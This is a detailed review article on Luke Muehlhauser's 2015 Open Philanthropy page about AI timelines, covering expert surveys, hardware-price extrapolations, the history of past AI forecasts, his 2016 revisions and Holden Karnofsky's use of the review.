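# Luke Muehlhauser's Open Philanthropy review "What Do We Know about AI Timelines?"

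## The 2015 review: its question, its evidence and its answer

*What Do We Know about AI Timelines?* is a short review of the evidence on when artificial intelligence (AI) might match people at most jobs. Luke Muehlhauser wrote it for Open Philanthropy, a funder since renamed Coefficient Giving, and published it in October 2015. An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of ability, given as a date or as probabilities over dates. Muehlhauser weighed surveys of experts, projections of computing power, guesses at the shortest route from existing systems to human-level ones, and events that could upset any forecast. His answer to the question in the title was "Very little." He put a 70% chance on AI reaching that milestone in 10 to 120 years, and three revisions in 2016 did not change that answer.

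Muehlhauser gave reasons to distrust the forecasts then in circulation, but he did not measure anyone's calibration, which is how closely stated confidence matches results. When a calibrated forecaster calls events 70% likely, about 70% of them happen.

### The author and the funder

Muehlhauser had led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that does mathematical research meant to make smarter-than-human AI turn out well, since 2011. He left in mid-2015 for a research post at GiveWell, the charity evaluator whose website then carried Open Philanthropy's work. In *A fond farewell and a new Executive Director*, Muehlhauser (2015) promised to keep supporting MIRI with money and as a close adviser, so his commitment to it was known when he took up the question. He had already covered much of the same ground in a post for MIRI, *When Will AI Be Created?* (May 2013). According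 to *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, a discussion guide to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, he concluded that nobody should be confident that human-level AI would take less than 30 years, or that it would take more than 100.

The timing of advanced AI mattered to the funder's grantmaking. In *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), a quick overview published in August, GiveWell worried that early grants would be largely wasted if the largest risks were decades away, because other people might do the important work later, when they could see the problem more clearly. But a research field takes years to build, and many AI researchers in a recent poll had given a 10% chance to human-level machines within ten years. GiveWell admitted that it had not vetted those judgments, and listed "how imminent" advanced AI was among its questions for further study. In September,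 GiveWell's co-founder Holden Karnofsky reported a grant of about $1.2 million to a research programme on AI risk. In *Open Philanthropy Project Update* (2015), he added that the cause had risen in priority and that further investigation would follow. Muehlhauser's page appeared less than a month later.

Muehlhauser (2015) states that he did no literature search for the review, because he had followed the small field closely since 2011 and felt he knew where to find its best recent work. Much of that work came from AI Impacts, where Katja Grace and Paul Christiano collected surveys and predictions, and he relied heavily on it. He probably missed little in a field this small, but the review reflects AI Impacts' choice of material. In one place, Muehlhauser's figures are better than AI Impacts' own.

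### What counts as human-level

Muehlhauser wanted to forecast what machines can do rather than how they do it. Economic incentives affect results more strongly than methods, so he thought it easier to predict how much computation a dollar will buy in 20 years than which chip design will provide it.

Muehlhauser chose high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as his milestone. The term comes from a poll by the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom and means AI that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. He defined it more precisely with four conditions, then showed how someone with a different worry would set them differently.

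| | HLMI | If the concern is jobs | If the concern is loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupations | 95% of those that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics lists | 70% | A chosen few, such as AI research, computer security and negotiation |
| Standard to match | Median paid worker | Median worker | 90th-percentile worker |
| Training time | At most 6 months | 12 months | 1 month |
| Cost | At most 10,000 times the worker's | The same as the worker's | Any |

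The cost condition alone makes these questions very different. A machine that did the job of a $50,000-a-year worker for $500 million a year would still satisfy the HLMI test, though no employer would buy it. A system that could do 70% of occupations at human cost would fail the test, even though it would transform the labour market. Two forecasters who agree about what will happen could therefore give dates decades apart because they are answering different questions.

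Machines improve unevenly, so a machine that reaches the median worker's level in the last occupation needed to meet such a threshold will probably be far beyond human level in many others. Muehlhauser expected AI to "woosh" past most such milestones, unless the abilities that matter most for improving AI came last.

Few forecasters had defined their target nearly this carefully. AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015) lists one survey that asked about machines "functionally equivalent to the human brain", another that asked about passing the Turing test, and a third that asked about AI roughly as good as people at science, mathematics, engineering and programming. Forecasts vary with the definition even when the respondents stay the same. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, report that 21 attendees of a 2009 conference gave even odds of AI passing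 a third-grade exam by 2030, passing the Turing test by 2040 and doing Nobel-level research by 2045. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, shows a wider gap in a single, much larger survey from 2023, with even-odds dates of 2047 for automating all tasks and 2110 for automating all occupations. Averaging across surveys with different wordings mixes answers to different questions, and Muehlhauser said he did not know how to correct for this.

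### The one survey he trusted

Muehlhauser had three objections to the existing surveys, and at least one applied to nearly every survey. In some, most participants were not AI scientists. Others drew mainly on people who worked on human-level AI or were enthusiasts for it, and such people presumably chose the work because they expect it to succeed. The rest had no objective rule for selecting participants, who were simply the attendees of a certain conference or people the economist Robin Hanson happened to have questioned.

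He thought that only one survey avoided all three, Müller and Bostrom's poll of the 100 most cited living AI researchers. They called this group TOP100, and it was one of four they polled in 2012 and 2013. "Only" is a little strong, because another of the four, the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, admits only published researchers. But just 10% of its roughly 250 members replied, and membership of one country's society is hardly a better way to choose respondents than attendance at a conference.

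Müller and Bostrom built the TOP100 list in May 2013 from a citation ranking by Microsoft Academic Search, removing researchers who had died and adding others to bring the list back to 100. Each researcher received a personal link and up to two reminders. The questionnaire opened with the definition of HLMI and a question about which research approaches might lead to it, so that people would think about the work involved before naming a date. Respondents then had to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption" and give the years by which they thought HLMI had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing. They could pick any year from 2012 to 5000, or tick "never". Twenty-nine of the 100 replied.

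| Probability of HLMI | Median year | Mean year | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2024 | 2034 | 33 years |
| 50% | 2050 | 2072 | 110 years |
| 90% | 2070 | 2168 | 342 years |

The means are later than the medians because answers could not be earlier than 2012 but could be thousands of years later. With 29 respondents, one person changing their answer from 2070 to 5000 would make the mean about a century later but hardly change the median. The medians are therefore the better guide to typical opinion, and the standard deviations are a sign of how little the respondents agreed.

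Muehlhauser used the original paper's medians for the TOP100 group, which are 2024, 2050 and 2070. AI Impacts' page *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll* gives 2022, 2040 and 2075, which puts the even-odds date ten years earlier. Those figures are identical to the page's row for all four groups combined, so somebody most likely copied the wrong line, either at AI Impacts or in Bostrom's book, from which the table comes. The mistake was still in AI Impacts' updated table in January 2024.

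Even the correct figures are biased toward early dates, because Müller and Bostrom left the "never" answers out of the averages. Across all four groups, 2 of the 170 respondents ticked "never" for the 10% question, 7 for the 50% question and 28 for the 90% question. The first two numbers are too small to matter, but the third is large enough to affect the median. If "never" counts as later than any date, the true median answer to the 90% question is at about the 60th percentile of the dates people gave.

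Seventy-one of the TOP100 group did not respond, and someone who finds the whole idea confused has little reason to. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a well-known critic whom Müller and Bostrom had approached as a speaker at one of the conferences they polled, told them "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire". To find out whether non-respondents thought differently, Müller and Bostrom picked 17 from the TOP100 group at random and pressed them by personal email. The two who replied gave earlier dates than the group, by 25 years against the median for a 50% chance, which puts their average at about 2025. Muehlhauser counted this as "some evidence" against a large bias toward early dates. It is very thin evidence, because the other 15 still did not reply and a sceptic like Dreyfus would be among the last to answer a second email.

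Müller and Bostrom said they meant their poll to "gauge the perception", not to obtain well-founded predictions. Muehlhauser wanted the poll repeated every three to five years, with a higher response rate and perhaps 300 researchers. He also proposed a Delphi exercise, in which participants see one another's reasoning and revise their estimates over several rounds. It would include both people who had long studied the question and AI scientists who had given very different answers.

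### Ten to fifty years away

A better response rate would not help if experts have no idea when AI will arrive. People often complain that forecasters always place AI about 20 years away, or just within their own lifetimes. Grace did not find the usual complaints compelling, and Muehlhauser did not fully accept them, but he thought a weaker version deserved attention. In that version, someone who has no idea when a technology will arrive feels that less than 10 years is too soon, since no clear path to it exists, and that more than 50 is overconfident, unless they have a very specific obstacle in mind. They therefore give a number in between, and would have done the same a decade earlier.

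If that is what happens, predicted dates should move later as time passes. Muehlhauser looked at Grace's chart of published predictions and surveys and judged by eye, without a statistical test, that the median forecast had moved later by about one year per calendar year, always staying 10 to 50 years ahead. He suggested checking old forecasts of other technologies, such as intercontinental missiles, space flight and quantum computers, for the same pattern.

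The suspicion is plausible, but the pattern would not prove it. A forecaster who sincerely believes that a breakthrough is equally likely in any given year will also name the same distance every year. Some of the surveys also don't fit the pattern. At a 2006 conference marking 50 years of AI research, 41% of respondents thought that machines would need more than 50 years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% said they never would. A 2005 survey of technology experts, few of whom worked in AI, produced a median of 2085, 80 years ahead. If the habit exists, it seems to be confined to people close to AI. That raises doubts about the TOP100 survey, in which researchers gave a median even-odds date 37 years ahead.

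Grace worried that optimists are more likely to enter the field, that short forecasts are more likely to be published, and that, judging by research on expertise, experts should be bad at this sort of prediction. On the last point, the review cites *How We're Predicting AI* by Armstrong and Sotala, which compared 95 dated predictions and found that experts contradicted each other. Muehlhauser added a 2012 study by Mullins, the most exhaustive look back at old technology forecasts he had seen. Still, he did not dismiss the surveys. Experts could have agreed that HLMI was at least a century away, but they did not. This is informative, but only modestly, because it concerns what experts believed and is only indirect evidence of what would happen.

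Projections of computing power gave dates similar to the experts' estimates, but Muehlhauser doubted that they were independent evidence, because the best-known projections may have influenced those estimates.

### Gut feelings and upsets

Some forecasters try to say only how soon HLMI could arrive. They list what current systems lack and estimate the least time it would take to develop it. Muehlhauser gave two examples of this reasoning. In the first, HLMI needs hierarchical planning, long-term memory, a union of logic with statistical learning and other capabilities that are not close to being solved, so it must be at least 20 years away. The second uses video games as a yardstick. The most general system of 2015 could not yet master the whole library of the Atari 2600, a 1970s console, so human-level play across the PlayStation 3 library must be at least 15 years away.

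Both have the same weak step, which is that the forecaster guesses how long each missing ability will take to develop. The forecaster also assumes that each ability needs its own solution, when one advance might deliver several. Muehlhauser had seen nobody use "much more than their gut" to set such bounds. He included himself, because he had reasoned partly this way when he confidently predicted that HLMI would not arrive within 10 years.

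Over several decades, outside events could also move the date a long way in either direction. Muehlhauser repeated a list of these from his 2013 post. An end to Moore's law (the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip), the exhaustion of easy discoveries, a collapse of society or a widespread reluctance to keep building AI would delay HLMI. Quantum computing, human enhancement or neuroscience that uncovered the brain's algorithms might hasten it. The TOP100 researchers assumed in their answers that nothing would badly disrupt science, so their dates leave out part of this risk, which an unconditional forecast has to include.

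One item on the 2013 list was a "tipping point in development incentives", and by 2015 Muehlhauser thought it might already have been under way when he wrote the list. Stuart Russell, an AI scientist at Berkeley, had pointed out that several applications had recently become good enough to sell. Small improvements were now worth large sums, which attracted more research money and led to further improvements. Russell estimated that industry had probably invested more in the previous five years than governments had since the field began. If Muehlhauser was right about the timing, even a close observer of the field had not noticed that one of the largest changes in its history had begun.

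### Why argument did not move the dates

Muehlhauser found that experts who disagreed widely about AI timelines mostly could not find out why, because almost no forecaster had written down enough reasoning for a critic to dispute a specific number. Forecasters relied on survey results and hardware trends, but also on intuitions they had never put into words and perhaps could not.

Muehlhauser's conversations made him more suspicious of the reasons people gave for their forecasts. He occasionally identified an apparent source of disagreement, such as how much past failures should count, or how to project progress in a field that had been poor for most of its history and was suddenly rich. Sometimes the other person came to agree with him on that point, but their predicted date rarely changed. He concluded that the stated reasons might be "epiphenomenal", meaning that they were by-products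 of the estimate and did not cause it, and he allowed that this could be true of his own forecasts.

This is anecdotal evidence, with no count of the conversations or measure of how large the concessions were. A person can also give up one argument and keep the same date because five others support it. But if the reasons do not determine the dates, then examining the reasons, which is most of what a reviewer can do, is little help in judging the dates.

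### Ten to 120 years

Muehlhauser concluded that surveys and hardware trends suggest, "but only weakly", that HLMI will probably arrive during the 21st century, and that both experts and laypeople should have very wide confidence intervals. His own 70% confidence interval was "something like" 10 to 120 years. Counting from 2015, that means he thought there was a 70% chance that HLMI would arrive between roughly 2025 and 2135.

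Muehlhauser warned that his HLMI interval was both "unstable" and "uncertain." By "unstable" he meant that if he forgot the figure and somebody asked him again, he might well say 15 to 90 years or 10 to 150. By "uncertain" he meant that he doubted the probabilities themselves. For example, he might give a 50% chance both to a fair coin landing heads and to a major European war in the next 40 years, but he would be less sure of the figure for the war because he had no clear method for estimating it. He knew of formal models for such higher-order doubt but had not studied them closely enough to endorse one.

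He also did not say how the remaining 30% divides between the years before and after the interval, or how the 70% is distributed within it. The median can shift by decades depending on these details. In a hypothetical example, not taken from Muehlhauser, 15% lies below 10 years and 15% above 120. A lognormal curve through those points, where the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve, has its median at the square root of 10 × 120, or about 35 years. A normal distribution (an ordinary bell curve) has its median at the midpoint, 65 years.

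| Illustrative curve | Median | HLMI within 20 years | HLMI within 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lognormal | 35 years | 32% | 62% |
| Normal | 65 years | 20% | 39% |

Both curves match the stated interval exactly, but HLMI by 2065 is more likely than not on the first curve and less likely than not on the second. The lognormal is more sensible, because the normal curve puts about 11% probability on dates before 2015, but the interval alone doesn't determine which curve is right. Adamczewski points out that turning a few probabilities from a survey into a full curve adds assumptions that the respondents never supplied.

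The even split is also an assumption, and the 15% chance it gives of HLMI within 10 years, about one in seven, is hard to reconcile with Muehlhauser's confidence that HLMI would not come that soon. Either "confidently" meant about 85% sure, or he placed most of the leftover 30% beyond 120 years, which would push every figure in the table later. The instability of his own estimates matters somewhat less. On a lognormal curve with even tails, an interval of 15 to 90 years gives a 24% chance of HLMI within 20 years, and one of 10 to 150 years gives 31%.

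## The 2016 revisions: computing power and the record of past forecasts

The October 2015 text is still on GiveWell's site, so readers can compare it with the final version. Muehlhauser rewrote the section on computing power in April 2016, added a section on past AI forecasts in May and removed one phrase in July. He did not change his conclusion, including the 10-to-120-year interval.

### April: the price of a brain's worth of computing

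Hardware extrapolation forecasts when human-level AI will arrive by estimating the brain's computing power and projecting when computers will match it at an affordable price. *Preliminary prices for human-level hardware* (Grace 2015) contains the calculation behind several of the dates in the revised section. The calculation uses four numbers: the brain's computing power, the current price of computing, how fast that price falls, and the price somebody would pay for a machine to replace a person.

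Computing power is measured in FLOPS, the number of arithmetic operations a machine does per second. Grace estimated that one FLOPS cost about a ten-trillionth of a dollar per hour in 2015, and that the price fell tenfold roughly every four years. If the brain needs 10¹⁸ FLOPS, matching it in 2015 would have cost $100,000 an hour. For a machine to compete with a person who earns $100 an hour, that price would have to fall a thousandfold, which would take about 12 years, until about 2027. Other estimates of the brain's computing power give very different dates.

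| Source of the brain estimate | FLOPS | Price per hour in 2015 | Year the price reaches $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hans Moravec, roboticist | 3 × 10¹³ | $3 | about 2009 |
| Ray Kurzweil, futurist | 10¹⁶ | $1,000 | 2019 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, simulating neurons' firing | 10¹⁸ | $100,000 | 2027 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, simulating cells' electrical activity | 10²² | $1 billion | 2043 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, simulating cells' chemistry | 10²⁵ | $1 trillion | 2055 |

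Each tenfold increase in the brain estimate delays the date by four years, and these estimates span more than eleven factors of ten. Moravec thought a machine brain would make economic sense only at about $1,000, while Grace expected somebody to build one once it cost $1 million, a difference that shifts the date by about 12 years. If prices fell half as fast as Grace assumed, the last date in the table would be 2095. Sandberg and Bostrom's own projections for a $1 million machine ran from 2019 to 2044 using supercomputer prices and from 2042 to 2087 using retail prices.

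In October 2015, Muehlhauser wrote that most people who had estimated when human-level hardware would be available gave dates between "a few years ago" and about 2055. According to a footnote, he had counted only Sandberg and Bostrom's projection for supercomputers. In April 2016 he replaced it with their projection for retail hardware, so his range now ran from "already available" to 2087.

His objections hardly changed. In both versions he pointed out that nobody knows how much computation the brain does, that the brain works differently from a computer, and that good algorithms can make up for weak hardware. Most AI scientists he had spoken to expected software to be the bottleneck. Computers had probably matched a honeybee's brain in computing power long before, yet nobody could build a tiny robot that survived on its own outdoors. Some forecasters added a few years for the difficulty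 of software, but every adjustment he had seen looked like a guess. In April he added that counting operations per second leaves out better algorithms and chip designs, and that he saw no clear way to project those.

In 2015 Muehlhauser listed the method's weaknesses without saying how much they mattered. The most important change came in April 2016, when he wrote that he was inclined to give the method "very little weight". This was the better judgement. As Grace noted, if Moravec's estimate was right and hardware mattered much more than software, the robot revolution should already have begun. It hadn't, so at least one of those assumptions was wrong, and the method gives no way to tell which.

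Muehlhauser already doubted that the projections' agreement with the expert surveys was independent evidence. Even independent agreement would mean little, because a range from 2009 to 2087 fits almost any forecast of AI this century. He still listed hardware trends in his conclusion as one of two reasons to expect HLMI by 2100, but after April that conclusion rested almost entirely on the surveys.

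### Do trends beat experts?

Muehlhauser cites Mullins (2012) for the view that trend analysis usually forecasts technology more accurately than expert judgement does. Immediately afterwards, he dismisses the best-known trend in AI forecasting. Mullins worked for a consultancy that checked old forecasts for the US Defense Department. New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) reports that the team extracted 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents and could verify 1,055 of them.

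The published version, *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013), found that quantitative methods were best at predicting when an event would happen, while experts were best at predicting whether it would. Muehlhauser left out this distinction. Of the nine attributes the paper tested, only the method and the time horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy, and shorter-term forecasts were more accurate.

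These findings give little support to hardware extrapolation. Past prices are a good basis for forecasting the price of computing, but no trend connects cheap computing to HLMI, so the forecaster has to rely on judgement for that step, and over decades, where accuracy is worst. The findings also count against the surveys, because questions about AI timelines are mostly about "when", which experts were worse at. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) wrote that he did not find the study's comparison with random guessing convincing.

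### May: what the early forecasters said

The May addition dealt with the common argument that AI researchers have repeatedly promised too much, so today's forecasts are probably too optimistic too. Muehlhauser read or skimmed several histories of AI and traced many famous predictions to their original sources. He put the evidence on a longer companion page, *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (2016), which he updated in September.

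Muehlhauser concluded that hype about human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973. In 1962 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that machines would be able to take over the hardest problems of science by 1978. By 1970 he had moved the date to about 1994, give or take ten years. Marvin Minsky, one of the field's pioneers, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation.

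Muehlhauser thought that some of the best-known predictions were less hyped than people commonly claim. In 1960 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon wrote that machines would be capable within twenty years "of doing any work that a man can do". But in the same passage he expected people to keep a comparative advantage in some manual work, some kinds of problem solving and some face-to-face services. Muehlhauser therefore doubted that Simon meant anything like high-level machine intelligence (HLMI).

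This is a weak reason, because people can have a comparative advantage in a job that machines do better, as long as the machines' lead is larger elsewhere. Simon himself distinguished what machines could do "technologically" from what people would go on doing "economically". A machine that could do every job but was too expensive for most of them could also meet Muehlhauser's own definition of HLMI. The full passage shows that Simon did not expect mass unemployment, but his technical forecast was still wrong.

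The case against the second quotation is much stronger. In a 1970 article in *Life* magazine, the journalist Brad Darrach quoted Minsky as predicting "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it and wrote a long rebuttal, though Muehlhauser could not find a copy. Bert Raphael, a researcher who had spent a lot of time with Darrach, said the article described the robot Shakey hurrying from office to office when nobody had demonstrated it to Darrach. Darrach also called Alan Turing "Ronald" and wrote that Shakey could explore the moon for months, when it could barely get down a straight corridor.

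Minsky later remembered thinking that AI would take "from four to four hundred years". The earliest record Muehlhauser found of Minsky endorsing that range dates from 1981, so hindsight may have influenced the memory. Even without the *Life* quotation, Minsky had predicted success within a generation.

A poll from 1972 is a better guide to ordinary opinion than any of these quotations. Donald Michie, a British AI researcher, reported when 67 British and American computer scientists in or near the field expected computers to reach adult human intelligence. Of these, 27% said within 20 years, 32% said 20 to 50 years and 42% said more than 50. (The figures add up to 101 because of rounding.) No such system existed by 2022, so the largest group was right, though its answer was also the safest because it covered every later date. AI Impacts (2015) found little information about the poll's methods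 and could not establish whether Michie had run it. Still, about three-quarters of the respondents expected it to take more than 20 years, at a time when the field was supposedly at its most optimistic.

### One wave of hype or two?

Historians disagree about when the disappointment set in. Some date the first "AI winter", a slump in funding and confidence, to about 1973, when US defence funding fell and a critical report led Britain to stop supporting AI research at all but two universities. Nils Nilsson, an early AI scientist, instead called 1975 to 1985 the field's "boomtimes". But Muehlhauser found his sources agreed that by the mid-1970s most researchers had begun to see how hard human-level AI would be, and that few experts still discussed it as a medium-term prospect.

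The boom of the early 1980s was mainly in expert systems, programs that copy specialists' decisions on one narrow task. One of them configured orders for the Digital Equipment Corporation, a computer maker, and by 1986 was saving it an estimated $40 million a year. The industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988. Senior researchers warned against overpromising while the money was still coming in, and introduced the term "AI winter" at a panel in 1984. Muehlhauser also noted that the collection of forecasts he used contained only three individual predictions of human-level AI from 1971 to 1992, all hardware extrapolations. The scarcity of predictions is weaker evidence than the warnings, because the collection was far from complete.

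If he is right, the argument from repeated hype is much weaker, because AI scientists were badly overoptimistic about human-level AI only once, in the field's first two decades, and many of them learned from it. A single episode gives little basis for deciding how much to discount a forecast made 50 years later.

### A few social circles

The collection began as a search that MIRI commissioned, which produced 95 dated predictions. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* is an edited version, without the duplicates, the survey results and the repeated predictions that one person had made within ten years. It had 65 entries, and Muehlhauser sorted them by who had made them:

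- 5 came from the earliest AI scientists, before 1971.
- 18 came from a close-knit group of futurists who emerged in the 1990s, many of them on the same mailing lists.
- 23 came from people whom the transhumanist Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012.
- 29 were "other".

These add up to 75, not 65. Muehlhauser also says the first three groups make up about 70% of the collection. Together they have 46 entries, which is 71% of 65 but only 61% of 75, so the 29 should probably be 19.

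The searchers had mostly found forecasts from their own circles. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the 1990s futurists, had co-founded MIRI, which created LessWrong, the website where most of Kruel's interviews appeared. Muehlhauser thought that searchers from the machine learning community might have found quite different forecasts. AI Impacts found that surveys gave dates roughly a decade later than public statements by similar people, which fits Grace's worry about publication.

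This weakens Muehlhauser's earlier suspicion that forecasters always place AI 10 to 50 years away. The collected predictions do fit that pattern. AI Impacts calculated a correlation of only 0.13 between the year of a prediction and the number of years until the predicted date, so the distance barely grew or shrank. But most of the predictions were made within 20 years of one another, and many of the forecasters knew each other. The constant distance may therefore reflect the views of a few dozen acquaintances rather than how people generally forecast technology.

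### Would 40 hours have been enough?

Muehlhauser also asked whether he would have seen through the optimism of the 1950s and 1960s. The most substantial critique at the time was Hubert Dreyfus's 1965 report *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*. After reading it, Muehlhauser thought it "largely correct, for roughly the right reasons", but he did not explain which arguments had held up. Some histories present Dreyfus as an ill-informed critic whom researchers were right to ignore. Muehlhauser had suspected the same before he read the report, partly because he expected little from a philosopher with a dissertation on Heidegger.

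Claude Shannon, who had more authority as the founder of information theory, suggested in 1961 that tasks such as pattern recognition and translation might need a new type of computer, in which groups of components worked together and no single component had an easily described function. Such a machine might be very hard to invent. Two years later, Shannon wrote that machines smarter than people were a long way off, if they ever came. John Pierce, who directed research at Bell Labs and claimed no expertise in computers, was "not at all converted" after hearing the AI pioneer John McCarthy's case for optimism.

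Muehlhauser guessed that with less than 15 hours of study, mostly spent talking to optimists, he might well have believed the hype. With more than 40 hours, as an analyst for a large funder, he would probably have ended up closer to Shannon's and Pierce's views. He might also have deferred to the experts or never read Dreyfus's report. He admitted he could never know how the report would read to someone who did not know what happened over the next 50 years.

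His own history makes that last worry serious. By 2016 he had followed AI forecasting for five years and known about the dispute over Dreyfus for several, yet he still leaned toward the wrong side until he read the original. Minsky and McCarthy had also spent far more than 40 hours on the subject. The 1972 poll supports him better, because it shows that many people close to the field were sceptical at the time. But they had already seen some early promises fail, such as machine translation, for which the US government cancelled its funding in 1966. An analyst in 1960 would have had less evidence.

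### July: the misread column

In July Muehlhauser cut a phrase about experts and novices from his quotation of Grace's list of common complaints about AI forecasts. The complaint came from Armstrong and Sotala's 2012 paper *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, which reported that experts and non-experts made nearly identical predictions. It found that 21 of 62 expert predictions (34%) and 13 of 33 non-expert predictions (39%) placed AI 16 to 25 years ahead.

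Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that Armstrong and Sotala's spreadsheet recorded how each person had arrived at a date, not whether that person was an expert. One of the possible labels was "expert authority", which seems to have covered both experts who gave no reason beyond their own intuition and non-experts who relied on what experts had told them. The label applied to 62 entries and not to the other 33, the same numbers as the supposed experts and non-experts.

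An AI researcher who argued from a model therefore counted as a non-expert, while Darrach, the journalist who wrote the *Life* article, counted as an expert. Good, Moravec and Kurzweil were in both groups because they had made several predictions and justified them in different ways. With the groups mixed like this, their predictions could easily look alike even if real experts and non-experts disagreed.

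Stuart Armstrong then regrouped the predictions by the forecasters' fields.

| Forecasters | AI 10–25 years ahead | AI more than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on human-level AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

Researchers trying to build human-level AI were twice as likely as other AI researchers to expect it in 10 to 25 years. This fits Muehlhauser's complaint that surveys of enthusiasts give early dates, but the groups are tiny and the table doesn't show who was right. Among predictions made since 2000, AI Impacts had 13 from the first group, 16 from the second and 6 from each of the others.

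Sotala accepted the correction in a post also titled *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*. He argued that the case against expert forecasts still held because experts contradicted each other, many past predictions had failed, and research on expertise suggested that people forecast badly without feedback. Muehlhauser had cited the 2012 paper for that last point, so he had no reason to change anything else.

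### Why nobody could score calibration

Many past forecasts were wrong. Armstrong and Sotala counted 15 predictions whose dates had already passed. But a failed prediction is evidence of poor calibration only if the forecaster was confident in it, and hardly any of these forecasters said how confident they were. Someone who makes 20 predictions with 25% confidence in each should expect 15 of them to fail. I. J. Good came close to giving a probability in 1965, when he called an "ultraintelligent machine" before 2000 "more probable than not", but one failed prediction at slightly better than even odds is almost no evidence of poor calibration.

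Later researchers had to supply the probabilities that earlier forecasts left out. Michie's respondents, for example, had simply picked a period. AI Impacts read "AI will arrive in about 2045" as a 50% chance of AI by 2045. Armstrong used the midpoint of any range, so he could date a forecast of "within about 100 years" 50 years earlier than one of "in about 100 years", though the two forecasters probably meant much the same thing. A calibration score based on such readings would partly measure the researchers' choices.

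Stated probabilities would not have fully solved the problem, because all these forecasts concern when one machine will arrive, so they largely succeed or fail together. A hundred rain forecasts for different days can show whether a forecaster is calibrated, because each day is a separate test. The TOP100 survey did ask for probabilities, but in 2016 its earliest median date, 2024, was still eight years away.

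## How Open Philanthropy used the review and what followed it

Open Philanthropy had to set its priorities long before anyone could score forecasts of AI timelines. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, published on 6 May, Karnofsky (2016) estimated at least a 10% chance that transformative AI would arrive within 20 years. He was highly confident that even the most thorough investigation would not put the chance below 1%. He wrote that Open Philanthropy would probably have worked on AI risk without this view, but would not have given it such a high priority.

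Transformative AI means AI that brings a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Karnofsky counted AI that could do the work of scientists in developing a technology with that much impact, AI that could do most of the jobs of 2016 at about human cost, and AI-based surveillance or weapons with equally large effects. He regarded high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as mostly a harder target. Muehlhauser's version of HLMI is easier to meet on cost, because a machine costing 10,000 times a worker's wage could qualify and still fail Karnofsky's test for jobs.

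### What the review contributed

Karnofsky cited Muehlhauser's review on the evidence from surveys and hardware trends. He discussed this evidence first because readers would expect it to be the best, but he thought it gave "relatively little to go on". Like Muehlhauser, he preferred the TOP100 survey, whose median and mean dates for a 10% chance of HLMI both fell within 20 years. A straight line between the survey's median dates for 10% and 50% gives about 28% by 2036, well above Karnofsky's minimum.

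He distrusted the survey mainly because he thought most respondents had answered off the cuff, without breaking the question into parts. He shared Muehlhauser's worry that enthusiasts give early dates, but also thought that people who extrapolated from past progress might have missed how fast the field was growing. OpenAI's backers, for example, had recently committed $1 billion.

Karnofsky relied more on long conversations with three machine learning researchers: Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, and Jacob Steinhardt. All three were his friends and early in their careers, and he acknowledged that they were not a representative sample. They and three other young researchers were listing "core open problems", meaning kinds of reasoning that people could do and AI could not. None of the problems clearly required many major breakthroughs or decades of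 trial and error, and several might have overlapping solutions.

Recent progress made this plausible. Deep learning, which trains large networks on data, had cut the best error rate on a standard image-recognition test from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.6% in 2015, compared with 5.1% for a trained person. The same general approach had improved speech recognition and helped the program AlphaGo beat a top Go player. Karnofsky thought that one to three more advances of similar breadth might be enough for transformative AI. Taken together, the group's opinions pointed to at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years.

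Muehlhauser had criticised forecasters who listed missing abilities and then guessed how long each would take. Karnofsky's advisers avoided part of that mistake by asking whether one advance could solve several problems. But their probabilities were still subjective, and Karnofsky did not share the list, so outsiders could not dispute its items.

The review had some influence on Karnofsky, who wrote that he would have thought "quite differently" if surveys had put the 10% date much later, or if computers had clearly been decades away from matching the brain. But he called these considerations secondary to his advisers' views. The review's evidence therefore did little to raise his estimate, though different findings could have lowered it considerably.

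He relied more on the companion study, which he used to answer people who dismissed AI forecasts because of past "false alarms". He concluded from Muehlhauser's history that researchers had been too optimistic in at least one period but fairly cautious since the 1970s. He thought there was a substantial chance that Open Philanthropy would have believed the early hype, but Muehlhauser guessed that 40 hours of study would probably have protected him from it.

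This answer is weak against a critic who thinks 2016 resembled 1960 because in both periods talented insiders had seen striking results and thought the remaining problems might be manageable. Counting false alarms can't show whether that comparison is fair.

### Can "very little" mean at least 10%?

Karnofsky agreed with Muehlhauser that there was "no solid basis" for estimating when transformative AI would arrive, yet called his own 10% figure "somewhat stable/robust". These positions are consistent, because a person who knows very little can reasonably give an event a 10% chance but would need more knowledge to justify a confident 1%. Muehlhauser's interval of 10 to 120 years implies a 20% or 32% chance of HLMI within 20 years, depending on which of the two illustrative curves described earlier is used.

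But the interval is compatible with a probability below 10% for the first 20 years. If the 70% is spread evenly between years 10 and 120, and the remaining 30% all lies beyond year 120, only about 6% falls before year 20. Karnofsky therefore needed another reason to put the probability above 10%.

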